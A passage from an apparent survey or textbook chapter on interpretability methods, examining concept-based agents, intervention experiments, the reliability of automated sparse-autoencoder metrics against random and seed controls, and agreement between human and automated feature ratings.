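Some researchers build the concepts into the agent. The network first predicts a list of named concepts from its observation, then chooses an action from those predictions. Researchers can overwrite a predicted concept by hand and watch what the agent does, without having to search for a direction that represents the concept.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a game of tag between two teams. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders, whose policy the researchers trained, try to tag them first. During training, a program supplied the true concepts, which included whether an opponent was within tagging range, which opponent to pursue, whether the attackers were coming from the left or right, and each opponent's position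 and orientation.

Overwriting the concepts mostly had the effects their names suggest. When the researchers forced "in range" to be true, the defenders tried to tag much more often. When they forced the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same opponent lowered their win rate. This fits the name "target" but is weaker evidence, because almost any serious mistake would lower the win rate.

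The researchers also replaced wrong predictions with correct ones. In simulation, this raised the win rate by at most eight percentage points, and no increase was statistically significant. The policy made far more mistakes on real robots, which move and turn differently from simulated ones. Correcting the mistakes there raised the defenders' wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games. Correcting only orientation and position produced 16 wins, while correcting only the other three concepts produced 4. The robots evidently lost mainly because they misjudged where their opponents were.

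Every action in this version of the policy depends on the concept layer alone, so we would expect the concepts to have some effect. The test is whether each one has the effect its name implies. Zabounidis and colleagues also built a version with a second channel, which passed 23 unnamed numbers to the policy alongside the concepts. Correcting this version's concepts on real robots didn't help, and its wins fell from two to none. The researchers suspect that errors still reached the policy through the unnamed numbers. But this version also lacked concepts for orientation and position, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the extra channel contributed to the failure.

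Naming concepts after training makes the test harder to interpret. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent had 16 concept slots, whose meaning it learned without labels. Each slot mixes two vectors, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence:

$$c = p\, c^+(h) + (1 - p)\, c^-(h),$$

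where $h$ summarises what the agent has observed and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The researchers named 11 slots after the part of the observation whose reconstruction was most sensitive to each slot. This is again an attribution method, and it produces the kind of hypothesis that Atrey, Clary and Jensen wanted researchers to test.

Sun and colleagues tested the slots by fixing $p$ at 0 or 1 on one map, with ten games for each setting. The unmodified team won every game. The team won no games when $p$ was fixed at 0 for the slot named "enemy unit 3" or the one named "self-state", and one game when it was fixed for the movement direction slot or the enemy unit 1 slot. When $p$ was fixed for either teammate's slot, the team still won eight or nine games at either setting. If the unmodified team also played only ten games, a drop from ten wins to six could be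 due to chance, so only the four slots that reduced wins to one or none clearly mattered.

The experiment shows that some slots have a causal role, but it hardly tests whether their names are accurate. If a slot stands for enemy unit 3, changing it should affect how the agents treat that enemy, for example how often they attack it. The experiment measured only wins, though, and a team could lose for many reasons. Setting $p$ to 0 also doesn't delete the slot's information, because the "absence" vector $c^-(h)$ also depends on what the agent has observed. A single recorded game gives more specific evidence: the slot for enemy unit 1 became less active as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died. But this is evidence of concept match, so it can't show how the slot affects the agent's behavior.

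### When an intervention misleads

One objection to all these experiments is that an edit can push activations outside their normal range, where the network's behaviour is little evidence of how it usually works. In the buzzsaw example, deleting the direction left one channel at −0.6, although this layer never produces negative values. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high intervention strengths can make their agent move at random, and Bush and colleagues found that success falls again when the strength is too high. Even a small change can ruin behaviour. Almost perfect reconstructions made Jin and colleagues' robot fail every time.

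This objection weakens a finding that an edit made the agent worse much more than a finding that it changed the agent's behaviour in one predicted way. A disrupted network is unlikely to hit more buzzsaws while avoiding enemies as well as before, or to solve a puzzle by the longer of two routes. Comparing the edit with random vectors of the same size is a further check. Researchers can also replace a feature's activation with its value from another frame of normal play, such as one without a buzzsaw. The network has produced each of these values before, though the combination may still be unusual.

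Redundancy has the opposite effect and hides real causal roles. Suppose an agent jumps if either of two buzzsaw detectors is active. Deleting one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Activating a detector when there is no buzzsaw would reveal its role, since the agent would jump anyway. This tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas deletion tests whether the agent needs it. A low score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no role.

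Deleting features in groups helps, but an autoencoder with 2,048 units has over two million pairs, so researchers have to choose which to try. It makes sense to start with units that share a name. Agents with memory can also recover from an edit over time. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on their agent, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. So an edit that lasts for one step may have a real effect that is gone by the end of the level.

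The choice of strength can also distort comparisons between features. The best values of $\alpha$ in Sokoban ranged from 10 to 40, but these values aren't directly comparable. Doubling a probe's weights doubles its output without changing what it detects, so the same $\alpha$ then requires a smaller change to the activations. If researchers used the same strength for every feature, the ranking would partly reflect how well that strength suited each one. Searching for the best strength for each feature is fairer, provided researchers measure the effect on levels not used in the search. They can learn more by measuring each change relative to the feature's normal range and plotting the effect over many strengths, with random directions on the same graph. A real effect should appear at strengths where random directions don't disrupt the agent's play.

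## Whether automated scores repeat and beat random controls

A single run can't show how much an automated score would change with a different agent, autoencoder, recording, or language model. Suppose a language model describes the units of a CoinRun agent's autoencoder, and the descriptions get an average score of 0.84 when tested. Repeating the final calculation on the same features and frames will give exactly 0.84. But a second agent trained from another random seed would be a different network, and a second autoencoder trained on the first agent would have different units. A new recording would contain different levels, and another language model would make different mistakes.

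The score also needs a baseline. If the same procedure gives 0.80 for an untrained network, then 0.84 is poor evidence that training produced the features. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in language models, so the size of the effects in agents is largely unknown.

### An audit of six automated tests

SAEBench is the standard set of automated tests for autoencoders trained on language models. Chanin audited six of its tests. One is the usual procedure of describing a unit and predicting its activity. Two others train probes to recognise a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few units. The newer of these two, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.

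The other three tests change the activations. RAVEL checks whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the units linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the units linked to gender are deleted.

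Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's own random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is clearly more than noise. The table shows this threshold for some versions of the tests. The number after a probe is how many units it may read, and the number after SCR or TPP is how many units the test deletes. The last column comes from a separate experiment with similar autoencoders.

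| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Could distinguish similar autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 | Yes |
| sae-probes, 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | Yes |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Describe and predict | 0.839 | 0.016 | No |
| Older probe test, 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | No |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | No |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 | No |

A difference of 0.02 in the describe-and-predict score between two autoencoders would be reliable, but it would only show that those two autoencoders differ. To find out whether one training method is better than another, a researcher has to train several autoencoders with each method.

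Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design from three seeds each and tested them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction rather than interpretability. On nine of the scores, a different variant won with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have picked a winner by luck. Pure noise would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time.

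The tests were better at distinguishing four autoencoders with very different designs. Their rankings of these autoencoders agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. But when SCR and TPP deleted 500 units, their scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder scored higher than a trained one.

A test can also give repeatable scores but measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin compared each test's ranking of 35 autoencoders with how well those autoencoders had recovered the known directions behind artificial activations. The probe scores matched recovery fairly well for single features, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76. With 16 units, however, the probes were more than 99% accurate on almost every autoencoder, so their scores hardly distinguished the better ones. TPP's correlation was close to zero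 at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with ten deleted units but −0.64 with 500, and even with ten it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. The artificial experiment couldn't include the describe-and-predict test or RAVEL because both need real language, so their low noise is evidence that they are reliable, but not that they measure what they are meant to.

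### Different seeds, different features

An average interpretability score can repeat across training runs even when the runs learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. On Llama 3 8B, the largest language model tested, two such autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. The overlap was higher for smaller language models and smaller autoencoders.

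Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature separately. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature "reappears" in another autoencoder if some unit there has a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big],$$

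where $d_i^{(0)}$ is its direction in the first autoencoder and $k$ runs over the others. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

Removing the stable features damaged the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Stable features also had 4.5 times as many perfect description scores. Unstable features often represented word fragments or punctuation.

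An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one autoencoder finds separate directions for coins, walls and speed, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the features reappear. Yet the two sets span the same space, and a probe could read all three concepts from either. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared but the space they spanned did. A judge would still find the first set much clearer than the second, so the seed could change the coherence score even if what the network represents stayed the same.

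The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same unit in the reference, each with a cosine above 0.7. The table shows their results for the language model Gemma-2-2B, in percent.

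| Autoencoder type | Training vectors | Same counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

With 5 million vectors, only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features were shared, yet reconstruction and probe scores were often still close to the reference. Having the same counterpart is a weak match. For example, one matched pair with middling cosine similarities consisted of a unit for medical words and a unit for mathematical expressions and code.

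These figures may also overstate how well features would replicate with a different random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the unit has the same number in both autoencoders. With thousands of units, this would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights.

Features from different training runs may affect a model's output differently even when their directions are similar. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar directions and how many pass a test of their effect on the output.

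### Scoring a network that has learned nothing

The simplest random control replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and reruns the scoring procedure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained new autoencoders on each randomised network, had a language model describe 100 units per autoencoder, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words.

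In the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In a further control, every occurrence of a word got a new random code, so the network couldn't recognise repeated words. The descriptions then did little better than guessing. A random network with consistent codes produces similar activations whenever it reads the same word, and an autoencoder can turn this into a unit that responds to a word such as "watermelon". The description of that unit is accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

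Heap and colleagues could still tell trained and random networks apart by how many different words activated each unit. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder directions at random, another fixed the encoder directions at random, and a "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at least 0.8. According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against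 0.72).

The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction, so training can still improve it substantially. The soft-frozen version's encoder, which decides when each unit activates, was also free to learn. The fully frozen versions did worse on several tests. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of units had a description score above 0.7. With a fixed random decoder, causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. However, in one comparison a single unit from the fixed-decoder version recognised concepts as well as one from a trained autoencoder, with 70% accuracy. Among tens of thousands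 of units, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders, and there seems to be no published rebuttal. Heap and colleagues moved towards the same position, changing their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that places the problem in the metrics. They also cite contrary results from the chess models of Karvonen and colleagues, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones.

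If a random network gets a high score, we can't conclude that features were learned just because they are easy to describe. The descriptions can still be correct. For example, if an untrained CoinRun network happens to have a channel that responds to yellow curves, a judge can correctly call it a coin detector. The trained network's features may still be meaningful too, since two networks can get the same score for different reasons.

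If an untrained network's features scored well for coherence, the "only if" part of the diversity hypothesis would be false for this measure of interpretability, because the network has had no diverse training. This problem would affect the human ratings of CoinRun features less, because a feature also had to affect the value function in a sensible way.

### Controlling false discoveries

Features of a trained network can match a concept by chance too. If 2,048 units are unrelated to coins and each has a 5% chance of passing a test for coins, about 100 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another as the originals but carry no information about the label beyond what the originals carry.

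A classifier then tries to predict the label from the originals and the copies together. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its copy the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A feature that adds no information is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are luck. The method accepts every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

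$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q.$$

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$.

Enkhbayar took the 512 units with the highest average activity in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and looked for units related to whether a film review was positive. With $q = 0.1$, the method accepted 129 units. The formula then allows at most 11 equally large negative scores, because $12/129$ is 9.3% and $13/129$ is just over 10%.

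Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the units are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. If two units carry the same information, the classifier may rely on one and ignore the other. The method also seems to have missed some units, since 332 scores were positive and 180 were not. Units without signal should score positive no more often than negative, so at least about 150 units probably carried some signal.

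The guarantee applies only to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false. The copies came from a bell-curve model of the activations, which fits autoencoder units poorly because they are often exactly zero. The experiment used only one layer and one random seed. To use the method on an agent, a researcher would also need to take frames from separate levels, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical and aren't independent evidence.

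### Hidden meanings and duplicates

A set of features could pass all these checks and still be poorly suited to explaining a network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that features should be "atomic interpretable units". Features and concepts should correspond one to one, and the set should cover all the concepts, contain no dead units and use only a few units at a time.

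Zhang and Wang point out that a simple average gives every feature the same weight, although a few features may account for much of the activity. They measure the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}.$$

They then divided each autoencoder's features into four groups by average dominance and tested descriptions from each group. The judge saw a description with three examples, one each of low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the examples by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Ranking avoids a weakness of yes/no tests on random examples. If a feature is so rare that no example activates it, any description gets a perfect score if the judge always says no.

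Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and didn't appear in every autoencoder design, but it was 5.9 points for BatchTopK autoencoders. The gap also persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often, and when they tried two describing models with two judges on six autoencoders. Dominant features also typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

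Near-duplicate units can be hard to spot because they may be active in different situations. In one autoencoder, a unit for "the" and a unit for possessives such as "whose" were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations raised the probability of the same next word. The CoinRun equivalent would be one unit for coins beside a wall and another for coins in the open, both with the same effect on later layers. A judge would count them as two clear features even though they represent one concept in the network.

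### What should carry over to agents

Seed dependence should carry over from language models to agents, because the autoencoder's objective allows many solutions. It may be worse where concepts occur together, as coins and long walls do in CoinRun. But most game-playing agents are much smaller than language models, and Paulo and Belrose found more shared features in smaller models. The agent's own training seed adds another source of variation, whereas the language-model studies hold the model's training seed fixed. Scores based on probes should be more stable than lists of features, since a probe can decode a concept from any set of directions that spans it.

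Random networks could score high or low as controls. They might score low because an untrained agent receives only pixels, whereas a language model receives words that already have meanings. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models. But CoinRun draws each object in almost the same colours every time, so random filters might separate objects quite well. In the Atari study by Anand and colleagues, probes recovered the game state better from an untrained network than from trained agents. The control is therefore most important for features that represent visible objects. A random network seems much less likely to produce what looks like a feature for the agent's later moves, because those moves depend on a policy it doesn't have.

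An untrained agent moves at random and sees different situations from a trained one, so a fair comparison must give both networks the same recording. Chanin's thresholds for reliable differences shouldn't be reused for agents, because ten thousand frames from 20 levels contain far less independent information than ten thousand unrelated texts.

### Agents, autoencoders and judges

Researchers can find out which source of variation matters most by repeating every step of the measurement. For example, to test whether dropout makes the features of CoinRun agents clearer, they could train several agents from different seeds with and without dropout, then train several autoencoders on each agent. The same judge models would score every autoencoder, using new levels each time. A judge model that tends to give high scores raises the scores of both methods equally, so this tendency doesn't change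 the difference between them.

With $n_A$ agents per method, $n_E$ autoencoders per agent and $n_J$ judges, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{auto}}}{n_A n_E} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_A n_E n_J}\right)}.$$

The three variances describe how much scores differ between agents, between autoencoders for the same agent, and for all other reasons, including the choice of levels. As an invented example, suppose that on a scale of 0 to 100 the standard deviations are 8 points for agents, 6 for autoencoders and 4 for the rest.

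| Agents per method | Autoencoders per agent | Judges | Scores per method | Standard error (invented data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5.4 |

Adding six agents per method halves the error, whereas adding six judges barely reduces it, despite quadrupling the number of scores. The last design is far more precise than the first, even though it uses no more scores. But it provides no way to separate differences between agents from differences between autoencoders, or to detect a judge who favours one method. A small study with at least two agents per method, two autoencoders per agent and two judges should therefore come first.

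Agents are also expensive to train. If an agent costs $c$ times as much as an autoencoder and the remaining noise is small, the best number of autoencoders per agent is about

$$n_E = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{auto}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}}.$$

With the invented figures and $c = 16$, that is three.

An auditor who wants to score one particular agent gains nothing from training more agents, and the judges' generosity no longer cancels out. If generosity has a standard deviation of 5 points, again an invented figure, two autoencoders and two judges give a standard error of 5.9 points. Using eight autoencoders lowers it to 4.2, and using eight judges instead lowers it to 4.7. The 4.7 figure assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. Eight versions of the same vision-language model might all mistake a small buzzsaw for a coin, and averaging their scores would not remove that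 error.

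## Agreement between human and automated scores

To learn whether people find features with high automated scores easier to understand than those with low ones, researchers have to collect human scores for the same features and compare the two sets. Using more agents, autoencoders and judges makes an automated score more precise, but it can't show whether people would agree with that score.

### Comparing scores feature by feature

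The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between human ratings and automated scores across features. Noise in either set of scores lowers it. If researchers know how reliable each set is, they can estimate the correlation without the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_A \cdot \text{rel}_H}}.$$

Suppose an automated score for CoinRun features has a reliability of 0.8, human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and the two correlate at 0.50. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to $0.50/\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.72. The two measures then share about half of their variance, compared with a quarter before the correction.

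The correction assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. If human raters and a vision-language model both see only a feature's top patches, both will miss its response to the velocity square, and this shared mistake will look like agreement. The reliabilities also have to come from the same kind of features as the correlation being corrected. Reliability is usually higher in a sample that mixes very clear and very obscure features, so applying that value to a more uniform sample would correct the correlation too little.

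The human and automated scores should also measure the same property. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automated measures for how clear a unit's examples are, how many distinct meanings they have, and how similar two concepts are. Its user studies compare these measures with human perception. A single human rating of "interpretability" couldn't show which of these measures works.

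Comparing human and automated scores averaged over whole agents is much less informative than comparing them feature by feature. Across the 14 CoinRun agents in the 2020 study, the percentage of unseen levels an agent completes correlates at 0.89 with its average human rating (a new calculation from the published figures), although this percentage is measured without inspecting any features. Almost any automated score that rises with the number of training levels would correlate about as strongly, even if it ranked the features within each agent at random.

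Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each agent's average from its features' scores before correlating them. They also need enough features, because with eight features from one agent, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.9. With all 112 CoinRun features, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.6. The published CoinRun totals don't allow this calculation, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any other agent that sees pixels.

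### Ratings and predictions in Diplomacy

The closest study of agents is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which used human ratings, automated ratings and tests of usefulness. Its agent was a large language model, Qwen3-235B, trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move their armies.

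The features came from a separate language model, Gemma 3 27B, not from the agent. The researchers gave this model transcripts of the agent's games and recorded which units were active in an autoencoder with about 262,000 units. The features describe what the agent wrote and did, so they can show that it increasingly talked like Napoleon, but not whether its own network has a feature for Napoleon. The study is therefore evidence about methods of scoring features, not about how interpretable the agent's representation is.

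The researchers looked for behaviour that became more or less common over 25 batches of training, and wrote each change as a hypothesis, such as "increases with training: ultimatums". Some hypotheses came from individual autoencoder features, and others from "Meta-Features", groups of features that a language model had judged to capture similar behaviour. The rest came from a language model that read summaries of the games and used no features.

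In the first user study, three developers of the training environment judged 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. For each one, they answered yes or no to whether it was helpful and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

| Source | Hypotheses | Rated helpful (%) | Rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game summaries | 14 | 90 | 86 |
| Meta-Features | 20 | 85 | 83 |
| Individual features | 20 | 63 | 72 |

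A language model also rated the features, and its agreement with the experts ranged from 75% to 95%. But the experts said yes so often that a program that always answered yes would also have agreed with them often. Its exact agreement rate depends on how the researchers combined the three experts' answers. The rate would equal the average rating if the experts always agreed with one another, and would be higher if the researchers took a majority vote and the experts' answers varied independently. The table gives rough estimates for both cases.

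| Judgement | Automated match (%) | Always yes, experts agree (%) | Always yes, experts vary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features, helpful | 95 | 85 | 94 |
| Meta-Features, interpretable | 90 | 83 | 92 |
| Individual features, helpful | 75 | 63 | 69 |
| Individual features, interpretable | 85 | 72 | 81 |

Each group had 20 hypotheses, so each hypothesis counts for five percentage points. The automated ratings therefore did better than always answering yes by two or three hypotheses at most, and possibly by none. The Meta-Features figures are especially weak evidence, because the researchers had already dropped features that the language model rated below 3 out of 5 for interestingness. If they used the same cut-off in the comparison, the automated answer for every Meta-Feature was yes, and 95% is the share that the experts accepted.

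The next test was whether the hypotheses helped language models make predictions. Three models served as judges. Each was given two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one, first without the hypothesis and then with it. A hypothesis passed if it raised the judges' pooled accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The pass rates were 90% for Meta-Features (26 of 29), 45% for individual features (9 of 20) and 21% for hypotheses from summaries (3 of 14).

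These rates probably exaggerate the differences between sources. One hypothesis from the summaries raised accuracy by 27 points but had a p-value of 0.65. With the stated 50 pairs and three judges, a gain of that size would have been clearly significant, so this hypothesis probably had far fewer usable pairs. In a side comparison, the average gains were 8.3 points for hypotheses from summaries and 8.0 for those from features.

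The choice of passages also made the test easier. For a behaviour that supposedly increases with training, the researchers chose a late passage where it occurred and a random early one. A judge could succeed by spotting the behaviour, even if it was only slightly more common late in training. However, drawing both passages at random only reduced the average gain for features from 8.0 to 7.0 points.

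Without a hypothesis, the three judges agreed barely more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.04. With one, kappa rose to 0.61, and when all three gave the same answer, they were right 97% of the time. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the hypotheses provide a real signal. But any shared instruction, even a false one, could make judges agree. The 97% is better evidence, although it depends on how the researchers chose the passages. They could have usefully added a control in which judges received hypotheses from other pairs, as Rogers and colleagues did in their study of robot features.

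### When people used the hypotheses

In the second user study, 32 people did the same task and gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Each participant first judged five pairs of passages without hypotheses and then the same five pairs with them. The published changes in accuracy ranged from −48 to +52 percentage points. The best hypothesis was that the agent increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence, and the worst was that it had less trouble with its tools.

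People were right 48% of the time without the hypotheses, about what guessing would give, and their average accuracy with them was also about 48%. The 12 hypotheses from autoencoder features raised accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, while the six from summaries lowered it by 16 or 17. The researchers concluded that even features that seem helpful "may be worse than useless to humans".

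The figures for individual hypotheses are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. There were at most about 15 responses per hypothesis, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least 13 points. Within rounding, each published gain equals the accuracy with the hypothesis minus 48%, so the researchers apparently used one baseline for every hypothesis instead of comparing answers on the same passages. A hypothesis tested on unusually hard passages would therefore look harmful. The gains vary more than guessing alone would explain, but some of that variation may come from differences in passage difficulty.

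The published results cover three hypotheses tested with both language models and people. The hypothesis about spheres of influence raised the models' accuracy by 42 points and people's by 52. The one about imperial role-play, such as adopting Napoleon's persona, raised them by 47 and 35 points. But the one about switching to foreign languages raised the models' accuracy by 34 points and lowered people's by 28. The researchers explain that several of the passage pairs people saw contained no foreign languages, which would force them to guess. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, but people were right only 20% of the time. Bad luck in a small sample is a likely explanation for the remaining gap.

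Experts rated hypotheses from summaries the most helpful, but these hypotheses did worst in both prediction tests. When hypotheses are grouped by source, the language-model judges therefore predicted people's performance better than the experts' ratings did. The ratings and test results differed partly because the test passages were short, while hypotheses from summaries often described strategies that develop over a whole game. Such a hypothesis could help a developer who has full transcripts but be useless for comparing two 250-token passages.

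The researchers also tried to improve play by giving an untrained agent instructions based on ten of the Meta-Feature hypotheses. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a significant difference ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$), but that $t$-value fits 20 games per condition, and the paper describes ten. With ten games, $t$ would be about 2.1 and $p$ slightly above 0.05. Even if the improvement is real, instructions that help an agent play may not help a person understand the agent.

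### Good agreement on images, poor agreement on topics

In image models, automated scores can match human judgements closely. Zimmermann and colleagues checked their machine interpretability score against the earlier human study, in which about 30 people did the same task for each of 767 units. The human and machine scores correlated at 0.98 when averaged for each model and at 0.80 for individual units.

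Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement for individual units seems to be noise, because thirty answers give only a rough estimate of how often people would choose correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this sampling error and found that even a perfect automated score would reach only about 0.82. The observed 0.80 is 98% of that, so little real disagreement remains.

They then used the score to predict which untested units people would find easy or hard. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 new participants do the task. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing units from the extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

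This is strong evidence that the program can replace people in this task. Both were given the same images and the same question, and the program's measure of similarity had been fine-tuned on human judgements. Simpler measures did much worse. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether units with one sharp peak of activity in the image are easier for people to understand, and found no meaningful relation. Researchers would still need to check the program's score on game images before relying on it for an agent.

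A validated score can stop working when researchers apply it to a new kind of model, as happened with topic models. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "painting", "painter" and "gallery". A topic is roughly comparable to a feature. Researchers once judged these models mainly by how well they predicted the words in new documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) compared this measure with human judgement by asking people to pick out an intruder placed among five words from a topic. The model that generally predicted new documents best had the topics in which people found the intruder hardest to spot.

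Prediction isn't coherence, so this result didn't rule out automated scores designed to measure coherence. Researchers adopted one called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, because it agreed better with people. For two words, it is

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)},$$

where the probabilities are the shares of short stretches of text that contain one word or both. If two words each occur in 2% of the stretches and occur together in 1%, their NPMI is 0.70. If they occur independently, it is zero. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

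Researchers then used NPMI to evaluate topic models based on neural networks. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) found no systematic human evaluations in 40 papers on such models. It compared two neural models with an older one, using 50 topics per model from each of two collections of text and at least 15 people per topic. One of the neural models clearly scored highest on NPMI. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in that model's topics but gave higher ratings to the older model's topics.

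NPMI calculated from Wikipedia correlated at about 0.44 with human ratings across individual topics from both collections. Noise in the human ratings explains very little of this weak agreement. One person's ratings correlated on average at 0.75 with the average of everyone else's, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.95 for the average of 15 people. Correcting for this noise therefore raises the correlation only from 0.44 to about 0.45.

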